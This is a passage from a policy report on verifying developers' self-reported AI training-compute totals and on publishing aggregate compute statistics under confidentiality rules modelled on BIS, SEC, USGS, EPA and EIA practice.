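| 10% | 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

The highest figure is 30 times the lowest, a gap equal to about two years of growth at Epoch's rate. A better estimate of OpenAI's capacity would hardly narrow this range, because the top of Epoch's interval for the company is only 1.7 times the bottom. To narrow it further, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI allocated its chips, which it doesn't publish.

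Companies also need chips for customers and experiments, which limits how many they will give to one training run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. According to the article, such a run would probably have occupied about half of the company's chips for three months, which Josh You said "would be pretty irresponsible".

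Averages from past spending can't determine the allocation either. The 22.6% share that Denain and Wu calculated for MiniMax's final training runs depended heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share fell to about 12%. These shares also cover all the models a company released over a year, so they don't give the size of any one model.

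Over several years, capacity may still be a reasonable guide to the trend in training compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI considers roughly in line with the growth of frontier training runs. But in a single year, capacity and training compute can move in opposite directions. Epoch believes GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, and describes this as an exception to OpenAI's long record of scaling up.

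## Whether self-reported totals can be checked

Outsiders can check whether a developer's published compute figures agree with one another, but checking whether they are true requires access to the developer's records. The AI Office has some power to demand those records, and BIS had more. Neither appears to have announced using that power to check a training-compute total. Researchers have designed ways for a developer to prove how it trained a model, but no developer appears to have used one on a frontier model.

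### Two calculations of the same run

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published the inputs for both standard methods. Its parameters and training tokens give about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Meta's reported total. For the hardware method, Meta's model card, a short technical summary of the model, lists 30.84 million hours of H100 use. At peak speed, the chips would have performed

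(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The reported total is about 35% of that. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak speed, so the two methods agree reasonably well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* allows a closer comparison. It reports that Meta measured 38 to 43% utilisation while the chips were training, and that the chips did useful work for more than 90% of the elapsed time, which implies an overall rate between 34% and 43%.

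The standard approximation is slightly low for this model. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a set of scripts for timing this training workload, counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for each passage of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the approximation. Most of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the passage. With NVIDIA's count, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the utilisation 38%.

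Meta's paper gives enough detail for a rough check on the token count. Meta processed about 8 million tokens per training step for most of the first 2.87 trillion tokens, and 16 million per step after that. At those rates, 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 1.15 million steps, which is close to the 1.2 million steps in Meta's schedule for adjusting the learning rate (which controls how far each step changes the parameters).

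Comparisons like these catch large mistakes. If Meta had misplaced a decimal point in its total, the implied utilisation would have been 3.5% or 350%. A twofold error is harder to detect. Doubling the total would imply 69%, which is suspiciously high, but halving it would imply 17%, which is poor but within the range Denain and Wu assumed for two Chinese companies.

Agreement between the methods doesn't prove that the inputs are right. Anyone can count this model's parameters because Meta released them, but outsiders have to take Meta's word for the number of tokens and chip-hours. The model card doesn't specify whether the hours include fine-tuning, so the pre-training run may have been a little more efficient than 35%.

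Meta's model card lists carbon emissions for three Llama 3.1 models, but these figures can't confirm the reported chip-hours. All three come to about 0.29 kilograms per chip-hour, so Meta almost certainly calculated the emissions from the hours.

For most closed frontier models, outsiders lack the inputs for either calculation.

### Records a regulator could compare

A regulator could check a reported total against records such as cluster inventories, cloud bills, electricity readings and training logs, which the developer or its suppliers keep for other reasons.

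Cluster capacity sets an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta had a cluster of about 24,000 H100s and used up to 16,000 of them for its largest model. With 16,000 chips, 30.84 million chip-hours take at least 78 days. The whole cluster, running at peak speed for 78 days, could have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the reported total. An inspector could therefore rule out a total above that level, but couldn't tell from capacity alone whether a total was too low. The cluster was also only a quarter of the size at which the American rules would have required its owner to report it.

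A cloud bill is better evidence of how much compute the developer used. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed, the Llama run would have cost between $46 million and $93 million. If the invoice listed chip-hours, a regulator wouldn't need to guess the price to estimate usage. The provider's copy of the bill would be even better evidence, because the developer doesn't control it.

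But a cloud bill usually covers everything a customer ran, and the final training run may be only a small part of that. A developer with its own chips may have no cloud bill. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own clusters, and the Chinese company Z.ai partly uses equipment it owns or leases.

Chip-hours are also harder to convert into operations for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this stage at 5 to 20% in their main text and at 1 to 10% in their appendix. Across both ranges, the same chip-hours could represent totals that differ by a factor of 20. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, hardware records will become a less precise check on the total unless the developer also measures utilisation.

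Electricity readings have similar limits, but they can help show when a run took place. At 700 watts per chip, the Llama run would have used about 22 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. The chips in a large run work in step, so they pause and restart together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this can make a data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts almost instantly. A detailed meter record might therefore show roughly when a large run began and ended, which a monthly total would not.

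Training logs are the most informative records because they can separate one run from everything else on the cluster. They can record every step, the number of tokens it processed, and every interruption, of which Meta counted 466 in one 54-day period. An auditor could add up the tokens and compare the dates with power or billing records. Because the developer produces the logs, they are strongest as evidence when an outside record supports them.

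### Legal powers and penalties

The three schemes differ in how easily officials or auditors could get these records:

| | AI Office, Articles 91 and 92 | BIS, with its 2024 proposal | Illinois auditors, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster capacity | Chips used for the run, on request | Reported for the largest clusters | If needed to judge compliance |
| Cloud bills | From the developer, if necessary to show compliance | From the developer or its cloud provider | Same |
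| Electricity use | Energy figure for the run, on request | Could demand records | Same |
| Training logs | From the developer, if necessary to show compliance | Could demand records | Same |
| Penalty for a false compute figure | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None set in the proposal | None specific to compute |
| Known check of a compute total | None | None | Not yet in effect |

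BIS would have had the broadest access. Under the Defense Production Act, as quoted in the Federal Register notice, it can inspect the records and premises of "any person", which would cover a cloud company or an electricity supplier as well as the developer. But the proposal didn't provide for routine audits. It gave companies 14 days to resubmit an incomplete answer, a procedure more likely to catch a missing total than a wrong one.

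BIS's general survey rules punish wilful refusal to answer. A company official has to certify the answers, so a deliberate lie might also have led to prosecution under the general federal law against false statements.

The AI Office's powers over models are narrower. It can request documents and any further information needed to show compliance, but Article 91 directs those requests to the model's provider, not its suppliers. An evaluation under Article 92 can include access to the model's source code, which might let officials confirm its architecture and parameter count, but they would still need the token count. According to a Mondaq briefing, the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model. The briefing doesn't describe a similar power for models.

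The same briefing points out that companies building on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the provider, including about its technical documentation. These companies don't receive the compute figure, so they are unlikely to notice if it's wrong.

The Office's fines are large enough to matter even to a big developer. But an estimate that is 25% too low is within the Commission's accepted margin, so officials would have to show that the error was larger than that, or that the company had misled them in some other way.

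Illinois auditors might check training logs if a developer claimed that its model was below 10^26 operations. If the developer accepts that the model is covered, auditors have little reason to check whether the total was 2 × 10^26 or 2 × 10^27, because the law treats both the same. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone measuring growth in training compute.

### Records made by the chips

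All of these checks depend on finding the right records and trusting them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed having the chips themselves record evidence of training. He wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs, but he also lists total training compute among the things an inspector could determine.

The scheme would work in four steps:

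1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model held in the chip's memory. It also saves a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint of that copy.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" for each run, with the data, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of who owns them, read the hashes, and ask the developer for the matching transcripts.
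4. The inspectors and the developer re-run a few short segments of the training to see whether each one leads from one checkpoint to the next.

A verified transcript would give inspectors the model's size and the data it processed, so they could calculate the total compute. To protect trade secrets, they would re-run the segments on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Until then, the developer would hand over only hashes.

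The number of chips to inspect depends on how much of the developer's stock the run used. In simplified form, the chance of finding at least one relevant chip is

1 − (1 − share of chips used × chance that a chip saved a copy)^(number of chips inspected).

A training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would occupy about 193,000 H100s for 30 days at full speed. That is 11% of a stock of 1.74 million, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Shavit suggests that each chip save a copy of the model's weights about once every ten days, so 95% of the chips in the run would hold at least one copy after 30 days. A chip chosen at random from the whole stock would have about a 10.5% chance of holding evidence of the run, and inspecting 21 chips would give a 90% chance of finding some.

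Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculates that finding every run the size of GPT-3 among ten million chips would take about 2.4 million inspections a year. He estimates that 232 inspectors could check a similar number of more powerful chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The inspections therefore look manageable for the largest runs, but much of the rest of the system was missing in 2023. Shavit describes his paper as a high-level design with open problems, and it reports no experiments. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. He also knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The calculation guarantees detection only of runs at least twice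 the size of the limit, because a copy saved before a run reaches the limit doesn't show that the run went further.

Shavit suggests that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs, a part of the design that could start without new chips. A published hash would reveal nothing about the model, but an inspector who saw the transcript years later could use the hash to check whether the company had changed the transcript since. The hash wouldn't reveal whether the company had also trained unreported models.

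### Testing a training transcript

Shavit's design works only if inspectors can recognise a false transcript, and repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests that need less compute.

Before training, the developer calculates a random number from a hash of the whole dataset. That number determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of the data would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily find another dataset later that fits the same run.

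The next test relies on a pattern the researchers found in language models. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For each training example, the inspector calculates

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this example.

If the transcript is genuine, the model's memorisation of a training example should usually peak at the first checkpoint after it trained on that example. The inspector needs to test only a sample of the data. Finally, the inspector re-runs any suspicious segments and compares the resulting parameters with the developer's.

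The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The researchers trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved 18 checkpoints after the start, and then simulated several kinds of false transcript. By sampling 1% of the data, they could tell honest segments from ones that left out as little as 5% of the claimed data.

That test detects a developer that claims more training than it did. A company trying to stay below a legal threshold has an incentive to claim less, and the memorisation test can't detect the extra training because the inspector doesn't have the undisclosed data. When the researchers added 50% more data to one segment, however, the model's parameters moved unusually far between checkpoints, and re-running the segment gave a noticeably different result. They acknowledge that smaller additions could escape detection.

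Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training. That figure excludes re-running any of the 18 training segments, and re-running one would add nearly 6%. For a very large model, the inspector would also need hardware that can reproduce part of the run.

By the usual approximation, the GPT-2 experiment took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly six million times less than Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers also examined published checkpoints from models with up to 1 billion parameters, and found that the memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tests would work on a frontier model.

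The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which is a more serious limitation for current models. The model generates much of its training material during training, so the developer can't fix the data in advance. Inspectors might be able to verify the pre-training but would still have to trust the developer's figure for the rest. They also have to see confidential data and model weights, unless a trusted cluster of the kind Shavit proposed is available.

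*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) called research on proving what data a model was trained on "nascent" and said developers typically didn't use such tools. As of December 2026, no one appears to have run Shavit's scheme or the tests from Choi and colleagues at frontier scale.

### Mistakes, definitions and false figures

A reported total can be wrong because somebody made a mistake, because the developer and the reader count different things, or because the developer is lying. The checks above work better for some of these problems than for others.

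Honest mistakes are common even in careful documents. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 148 of 419 unexpected interruptions as 30.1%, but the correct share is 35.3%. The paper also gives 1.8 trillion training tokens for Llama 2, though Meta had previously reported 2 trillion. In *UberWeb*'s table of training compute, the total for the model Tri-7B is 11% higher than its listed parameters and tokens imply, probably because the parameter count was rounded. Simple arithmetic can reveal errors like these, and a second calculation by a different method should catch most of the large ones.

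Even after a perfect audit, reported totals can differ because of how training compute is defined. Two auditors could read the same logs and agree on every operation, but report different totals because only one included synthetic data generation. Separate figures for each stage of training would resolve the difference, while more inspection would not. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, since it takes no new evidence.

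Lying is the hardest to detect because a developer that invents one figure can adjust the others to match. Comparing two of the developer's own calculations therefore helps little. A regulator needs evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's records, or can no longer change, such as a hash it published before anyone questioned the total. Random inspections and large fines also make lying riskier.

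A developer has less reason to lie if its model is far above a legal threshold. It gains little under current laws by reporting 30 times the threshold instead of 50, although it might still want to mislead competitors if it expected the figure to leak.

### How much error a trend can absorb

For measuring growth, a consistent error matters much less than a changing one. Suppose the largest training run grows fivefold every year, from 10^25 FLOP in the first year to 6.25 × 10^27 in the fifth. The table shows what happens if developers report only half the true total, either throughout or from the third year on:

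| Year | True total (FLOP) | Half reported throughout | Half reported from year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 6.25 × 10^26 | 6.25 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 6.25 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| Average growth per year | 5.0 times | 5.0 times | 4.2 times |

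If every figure is half the true one, the growth rate is still right. If the understatement begins midway, average growth appears to be 4.2 times a year, and growth between the second and third years appears to be only 2.5 times. An analyst could easily mistake that for a real slowdown.

An understatement that gradually worsens is harder to notice. If the share of the true total that developers counted fell by 10% each year, reported growth would be a steady 4.5 times a year, with no sudden break. This could happen without dishonesty, for example if a stage of training that developers don't count takes up a growing share of the total.

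The general rule is

measured growth = true growth × (reported share at the end ÷ reported share at the start)^(1 ÷ years).

If true growth is five times a year, a 20% drop in the reported share of the total over one year lowers measured growth to four times. Over four years, the share would have to fall by about 59% to lower the measured annual growth rate by the same amount.

A regulator could therefore learn something about growth without verifying any total exactly. If it collected chip-hours along with each total, it could calculate the implied utilisation every year. A sudden fall, say from 35% to 17%, would be a reason to ask questions. The developer might have changed what it counts, understated its total, or moved more of its training to reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently.

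## Statistics published from confidential business reports

American agencies regularly publish statistics from reports that companies file confidentially, even in industries with only a few firms. Under their rules, an agency could probably publish the total training compute of five AI developers, as long as the smaller developers used enough compute to hide the leader's exact figure. With only three developers, it would often have to withhold the total. Publishing the number of developers that exceed each of several compute levels would reveal less and still allow a fair estimate of growth.

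### How five agencies do it

The closest precedent is BIS's surveys of other industries, which it conducts under the same law as its AI survey, the Defense Production Act. Most of these surveys ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, according to the Federal Register notice on the AI rule. Section 705(d) of the Act makes the answers confidential, but BIS interprets it as allowing the agency to publish statistics. In one survey letter, BIS assures companies that their information "cannot be published or disclosed, other than in aggregate form". In another survey document, BIS promises not to name any organisation in its published results and reports completing over 60 industry assessments since 1986. The fact that a company took part is also exempt from Freedom of Information requests.

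BIS's *U.S. Bare Printed Circuit Board Industry Assessment* (2017) is one of the published results of its survey programme, which produces occasional studies with no fixed schedule. When BIS sought to renew the programme in 2025, it expected about 28,000 respondents, but the AI rule, which would have used the same programme, covered at most 15 companies.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes quarterly totals, averages and percentiles in *Private Fund Statistics*. The figures come from the confidential Form PF, on which managers with at least $150 million in hedge funds and other private funds report their assets, borrowing and investments. The edition for the first quarter of 2025 used filings received up to 13 November, so it came out at least seven months after the quarter ended. SEC staff contact managers about errors, remove filings that look wrong and revise earlier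 statistics, and these practices would be useful for compute reports too. The SEC (2025) told Congress that its staff also use the filings to inform policy, so one set of reports can serve both a regulator and the public.

Most groups in the SEC's tables contain hundreds of managers, but the SEC also publishes total assets of $381 billion for one class of cash-like funds with only 21 managers. It masks smaller numbers with asterisks. In a table of funds that have parallel accounts following the same strategy, it masks the numbers for two of the seven categories. Subtracting the other five from the published total shows that the two hidden numbers add up to 12, but not what each number is.

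The US Geological Survey (USGS) sometimes has to protect a single producer's data. One operation in Nevada accounts for all commercial-scale lithium production in the United States, and Jaskula (2026), in *Lithium*, marks its output as withheld. The report also withholds US consumption, because anyone could subtract imports and add exports to calculate the output. The world total excludes the United States for the same reason. The report gives net imports as a share of consumption only as "more than 50%". With imports of 3,800 tons and exports of 2,000 tons, that still implies that the operation produced less than 1,800 tons in 2025, ignoring changes in stocks.

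These estimates for 2025 came out in February 2026, so agencies can use confidential data while it is still recent. The USGS (2026) also reported that American lithium production had increased, without giving the figures, even though essentially one company accounts for that production.

Having more companies in an industry doesn't guarantee that its statistics will be published. Seven American companies can process tungsten, but *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026) withholds the country's recycled output, consumption and stocks to protect proprietary data. This may be because one or two of the seven account for most of the output, or because some were not active.

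The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often publishes ranges instead. Every four years, companies report how much of each chemical they made or imported, generally if one site handled at least 25,000 pounds in a year. EPA's *Using the CDR Database* explains that in the 2020 reports, a company could claim that its production volume was confidential without justifying the claim at the time. EPA published exact volumes for a chemical if no company made this claim, and otherwise gave the national total as a range. National totals in the latest data can also be either exact figures or ranges, according to EPA's *2024 Chemical Data Reporting (CDR) Public Database Data Dictionary* (2026).

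Some ranges are fairly narrow. EPA's *Chemical Production Data* puts iron ore agglomerates at 40 to 50 billion pounds in 2019, although only five sites reported any. For smaller volumes, a range can be as wide as 1 to 5 billion pounds.

EPA publishes its data slowly. Companies filed their volumes for 2020 to 2023 in 2024, and the agency released them in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Updates Public Data on Chemicals Made in, Imported Into US* (2026). EPA will next collect reports in 2028. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would grow about fortyfold between the end of 2023 and April 2026, so a compute series on this timetable would be useful mainly as a historical record.

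The Energy Information Administration (EIA) must by law protect answers to nearly 50 surveys, which range in frequency from monthly to once every four years. *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews* (Kinyon, 2024) describes two kinds of protection. Ten surveys are covered by a law that permanently protects the answers and allows their use only for statistical purposes. In almost 40 others, the EIA protects selected answers under an exemption to the Freedom of Information Act, so it may use them for other purposes and can set a time limit on secrecy. In both cases, it mostly publishes totals and withholds any that could reveal a respondent's answers.

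### Deciding whether a total is safe

Suppose five developers each report the compute used in their largest training run of the year. In units of 10^26 FLOP, A used 6, B 3, C 1, D 0.6 and E 0.4, for a total of 11, or 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Before publishing this total, an agency has to make sure that nobody, including the other developers, can use it to work out any one company's figure too closely.

Agencies usually start by requiring a minimum number of companies in each published total. A total for two companies is unsafe because each can subtract its own figure and get the other's. The US Census of Agriculture requires at least three farms, according to a working paper by FCSM, a committee of federal statisticians. A total for five AI developers would meet that minimum.

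A dominance rule limits the share of the total that the largest companies may hold. If the limit for the top two is 80%, this total fails because A and B hold 9 of the 11, or 82%.

The EIA mainly relies on the p% rule, which tests how closely the second-largest company could estimate the largest one's figure. B knows its own figure, so it can subtract 3 from 11 and conclude that A used at most 8. That is too high by 2, the amount that C, D and E used together. The rule requires this margin to be at least a set percentage of the largest figure:

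T − C1 − C2 ≥ p% × C1

T is the total, C1 the largest figure and C2 the second largest. If p is 10, the margin has to be at least 0.6, so this total passes easily.

Kinyon notes that the EIA keeps its value of p secret. If B knew the agency had used 10%, B could infer that 8 was at least 1.1 times A's figure and lower its upper limit for A from 8 to about 7.3.

With only three developers, at 6, 3 and 0.4, the total fails both the dominance rule and the p% rule:

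| | Five developers | Three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Total (10^26 FLOP) | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| At least three companies | Passes | Passes |
| Top two hold at most 80% | Fails, at 82% | Fails, at 96% |
| Smaller developers hold at least 0.6 | Passes, at 2.0 | Fails, at 0.4 |
| B's upper limit for A, whose true figure is 6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |

The dominance and p% rules give different results for the five developers because the dominance rule measures only industry concentration. The p% rule is closer to measuring how much a rival could learn, which is what a company would worry about.

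### Protecting the figures

An agency that withholds one number often has to withhold others. Suppose A, B and C are American and D and E are European, and the agency wants to publish a total for each group. It can't publish the European total of 1, because D and E could each work out the other's figure. The American total of 10 passes the p% rule, but the agency has to withhold that too, because anyone could subtract it from the overall total of 11 to get the European total. The Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* calls such omissions complementary suppressions. The lithium consumption figure is missing for the same reason.

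The Census Bureau sometimes publishes a range instead of withholding a figure. An agency could report that the three developers' total was between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. B would then know only that A used less than 7 × 10^26. But if the total rose to 4.4 × 10^27 the next year and the agency reported a range of 2 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27, readers could tell only that it had grown by a factor of 2 to 10.

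Delayed publication still reveals a figure, but the figure is less valuable to competitors by then. At Epoch's rate, training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 in seven and a half months, which is roughly the SEC's minimum delay.

An agency can also add noise, for example by multiplying each company's figure by a random number near 1 before calculating the total. The Census Bureau's *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023) describes this as the existing method for protecting local statistics on employment and payrolls. But noise can distort growth. Suppose company A's compute grows from 6 × 10^26 to 30 × 10^26 FLOP. If the agency raised the first figure by 10% and lowered the second by 10%, they would become 6.6 × 10^26 and 27 × 10^26, and fivefold growth would look like 4.1-fold growth. Kinyon writes that the direction of the noise for large companies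 must typically stay the same over time, which largely avoids this problem.

The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may no longer be allowed to use noise. A Commerce Department order limits them to two older methods, according to APDU (2026), an association of data users that criticises the order. According to EIG's *A New Threat to Economic Data*, the policy makes "coarsening", which means publishing less detail, the preferred method and allows suppression only "as a last resort". The Census Bureau had planned to use noise in its 2026 survey of manufacturers' energy use, but the order seems to rule that out. In The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026), the Bureau's acting director says the Bureau hasn't changed how it interprets its confidentiality law.

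BIS is also part of the Commerce Department. APDU's account names only the two statistical agencies, so the order may not apply to BIS. Even so, planning a compute series around ranges would be safer than relying on noise.

### Options for a handful of developers

To see which statistics would show growth, suppose that in the second year the five developers use 30, 12, 8, 3 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for a total of 55. An agency could publish several statistics from these figures:

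| Statistic | Growth it shows | What it reveals about one company |
|---|---|---|
| Total for each year | 5.0 times | An upper limit for A, a third too high in year 1 |
| Same totals, two years late | 5.0 times, two years late | The same limit, but on an old figure |
| Ratio of the two totals | 5.0 times | No one's compute, but perhaps a large company's growth |
| Median for each year | 8.0 times | C's exact figure |
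| Counts above five thresholds | About 5.0 times | A's figure to within a factor of about three |

The median is the worst choice. With five developers, it is the third-largest figure, so the agency would be publishing C's exact compute. It also misses growth among the largest companies, which is what most people want to measure. This happens even in large groups. In the SEC's data on about 2,000 large hedge funds, median assets rose about 8% between early 2023 and early 2025, from $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion, while the mean rose by a third, from $3.9 billion to $5.2 billion.

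The ratio of two years' totals gives the growth rate without disclosing any developer's compute, but it can reveal how fast the largest developer is growing. Suppose the only three developers, A, B and C, increase their compute from 6, 3 and 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year to 30, 12 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the second. The ratio of the totals is 4.7. B knows that its own compute grew fourfold, so the other two combined must have grown faster. Even if B can only guess that they used between 4 and 10 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year, it can calculate that their combined compute grew by a factor of between 4.9 and 5.2. A, whose compute grew fivefold, accounts for nearly all of that growth. With five developers, B would learn only the combined growth of the other four.

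Publishing current ratios would also defeat the purpose of delaying totals. If an agency held back each total for two years, readers could multiply the latest published total by the ratios since then to calculate the current one.

Counts of companies take more work to interpret. With thresholds spaced about half a factor of ten apart, the example gives:

| Developers above | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
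| 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 | 5 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 5 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 5 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the counts | 12 | 19 |

The sum rises by one each time a developer passes a threshold. It rises by 7 here, so the five developers passed an average of 1.4 thresholds each. Each threshold represents growth of about √10, or 3.2 times, so average growth is

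10^(0.5 × 7 ÷ 5) = 10^0.7 ≈ 5.0 times.

The true geometric mean for the five companies is 5.3. The close match is partly luck. With five developers, an estimate like this would typically be off by a factor of about 1.2, assuming their positions between the thresholds are roughly random. That is accurate enough to tell fivefold growth from twofold growth, and the estimate would improve over several years. Following the same five companies also avoids a problem with counting models, as the EU list might allow, because that count changes when companies release more or fewer models.

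Agencies differ on whether they could publish such small counts. The Census Bureau doesn't treat the number of business establishments as a disclosure, so its Economic Census can show that number even where it withholds the value. The SEC goes further and counts funds by confidential characteristics, reporting in early 2025 that 47 large hedge funds had gross assets at least ten times their net assets. British rules are stricter. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) says that business surveys under the Statistics of Trade Act shouldn't reveal the exact number of contributors to a figure if there are fewer than five. If that applied to this table, six of its ten counts would be too small to publish.

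Two statistics that are each safe to publish alone can reveal too much when published together. B can tell from the total alone that A used at most 8 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year. It can tell from the counts alone that A used between 5 × 10^26 and 15 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the three smaller developers used at least 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP between them. If the agency published both statistics, B could narrow A's figure to between 5 × 10^26 and 6.85 × 10^26 FLOP, so the agency would do better to publish only one.

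### Objections to publication

The small number of frontier developers is the most serious difficulty, and the standard rules may understate it. The p% rule assumes that B knows nothing about the smaller companies, but AI developers can read public estimates. If B could estimate the combined compute of C, D and E to within 20%, it could calculate from the published total that A used between 5.6 and 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

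A legal threshold makes this worse. Suppose a law covers only developers above 10^26 FLOP, and three qualify: A, B and C, at 6, 3 and 1.1 times 10^26. Their total of 10.1 passes the p% rule because C's 1.1 is more than the required 0.6. But B knows that C is above 1, so it can subtract 1 and its own 3 from the total and conclude that A used less than 6.1, which is within 2% of the true figure. The agency could prevent this by counting only the amount of C's compute above the threshold as protection. That amount is 0.1, less than the required 0.6, so the agency would withhold the total.

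Developers can also object that their compute is a trade secret and that even a rough figure helps competitors estimate their spending. This objection has some merit for a current total covering three companies. It is weaker for counts or wide ranges, which may be no more precise than what competitors can already find. Epoch's best confidence grade allows an error of up to a factor of three, which is about as much uncertainty as the counts leave about A. EPA's practice also shows that an agency can accept a company's confidentiality claim and still publish useful information.

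Companies could agree to publication, but one company's consent can expose another. British law allows publication of a table that would reveal a business's figures if that business agrees in writing. Suppose developer A in the three-developer example publishes its own figure of 6. Anyone can then subtract it from the total of 9.4, leaving 3.4 for the other two, and the smallest developer can subtract its own 0.4 to get B's exact figure. An agency would therefore need B's consent as well, and before each release it would have to check what companies had already disclosed. The US Census of Agriculture avoids this problem by not accepting consent.

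Another objection, on national-security grounds, is that foreign governments could learn how fast American developers are scaling up. But BIS has surveyed the semiconductor and rocket-propulsion industries, which are similarly sensitive. Its *Industrial Base Assessment* of the space industry, conducted with the Air Force and NASA, provided for releasing data in aggregate form. A foreign government would learn little about what a company is training now from an annual compute figure published several months late.

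The objection is stronger for planned runs, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted companies to report six months ahead. In a recent survey, BIS describes any forecasts it asks for as speculative and "for aggregate, statistical purposes". A published total of planned compute would still give competitors and foreign governments warning of a large run before it began.

Growth rates can also mislead when the group of reporting companies changes. Suppose a sixth developer joins in the second year with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The total rises from 55 × 10^26 to 60 × 10^26, and growth since the first year appears to be about 5.5 times instead of 5. Changes in the reporting threshold have a similar effect, and EPA warns users of its chemical data to allow for them. The agency can avoid this distortion by calculating growth only from companies that reported in both years. However, if it published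 second-year totals both with and without the new developer, anyone could subtract one from the other to get the newcomer's figure. It should publish only one of them, and a growth rate for the companies present in both years would be more useful.

### What the law would have to change

In the United States, section 705(d) may not need to change, because BIS already interprets it as allowing the publication of aggregate statistics. BIS would still need to require reporting through a new survey, under authorities that Congress has to keep renewing. The survey would have to ask for total compute and define what counts as training.

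Congress could instead give the job to a statistical agency. Under the law that covers ten of the EIA's surveys, officials can use answers only for statistics, so a developer wouldn't have to worry that an honest figure would be used against it. The British guidance warns that companies that don't trust an agency to protect their data may be reluctant to respond or may supply poor data. But officials couldn't use the answers to check whether a developer had crossed a legal threshold. They also couldn't release old individual figures, because the law's protection doesn't expire.

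The EU may already have enough information for a basic count, because providers' notifications should include compute estimates. Article 78 protects trade secrets, but a count that passed a disclosure test shouldn't reveal any. An annual total would be harder to produce, because some notifications contain forecasts and the AI Office may request only what it needs for its tasks. The simplest amendment would make publishing compute statistics one of those tasks.

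The states don't collect compute totals, so they would have to do that first. California and Illinois would probably need to amend their statutes, while New York's office may already have the power to request the figures. California's requirement that its annual summary of safety incidents be anonymised and aggregated offers some wording to copy. New York would have an extra difficulty. BIS can keep participation secret, but New York must publish the names of the large developers that register, so a rival would know exactly which companies were in the total.
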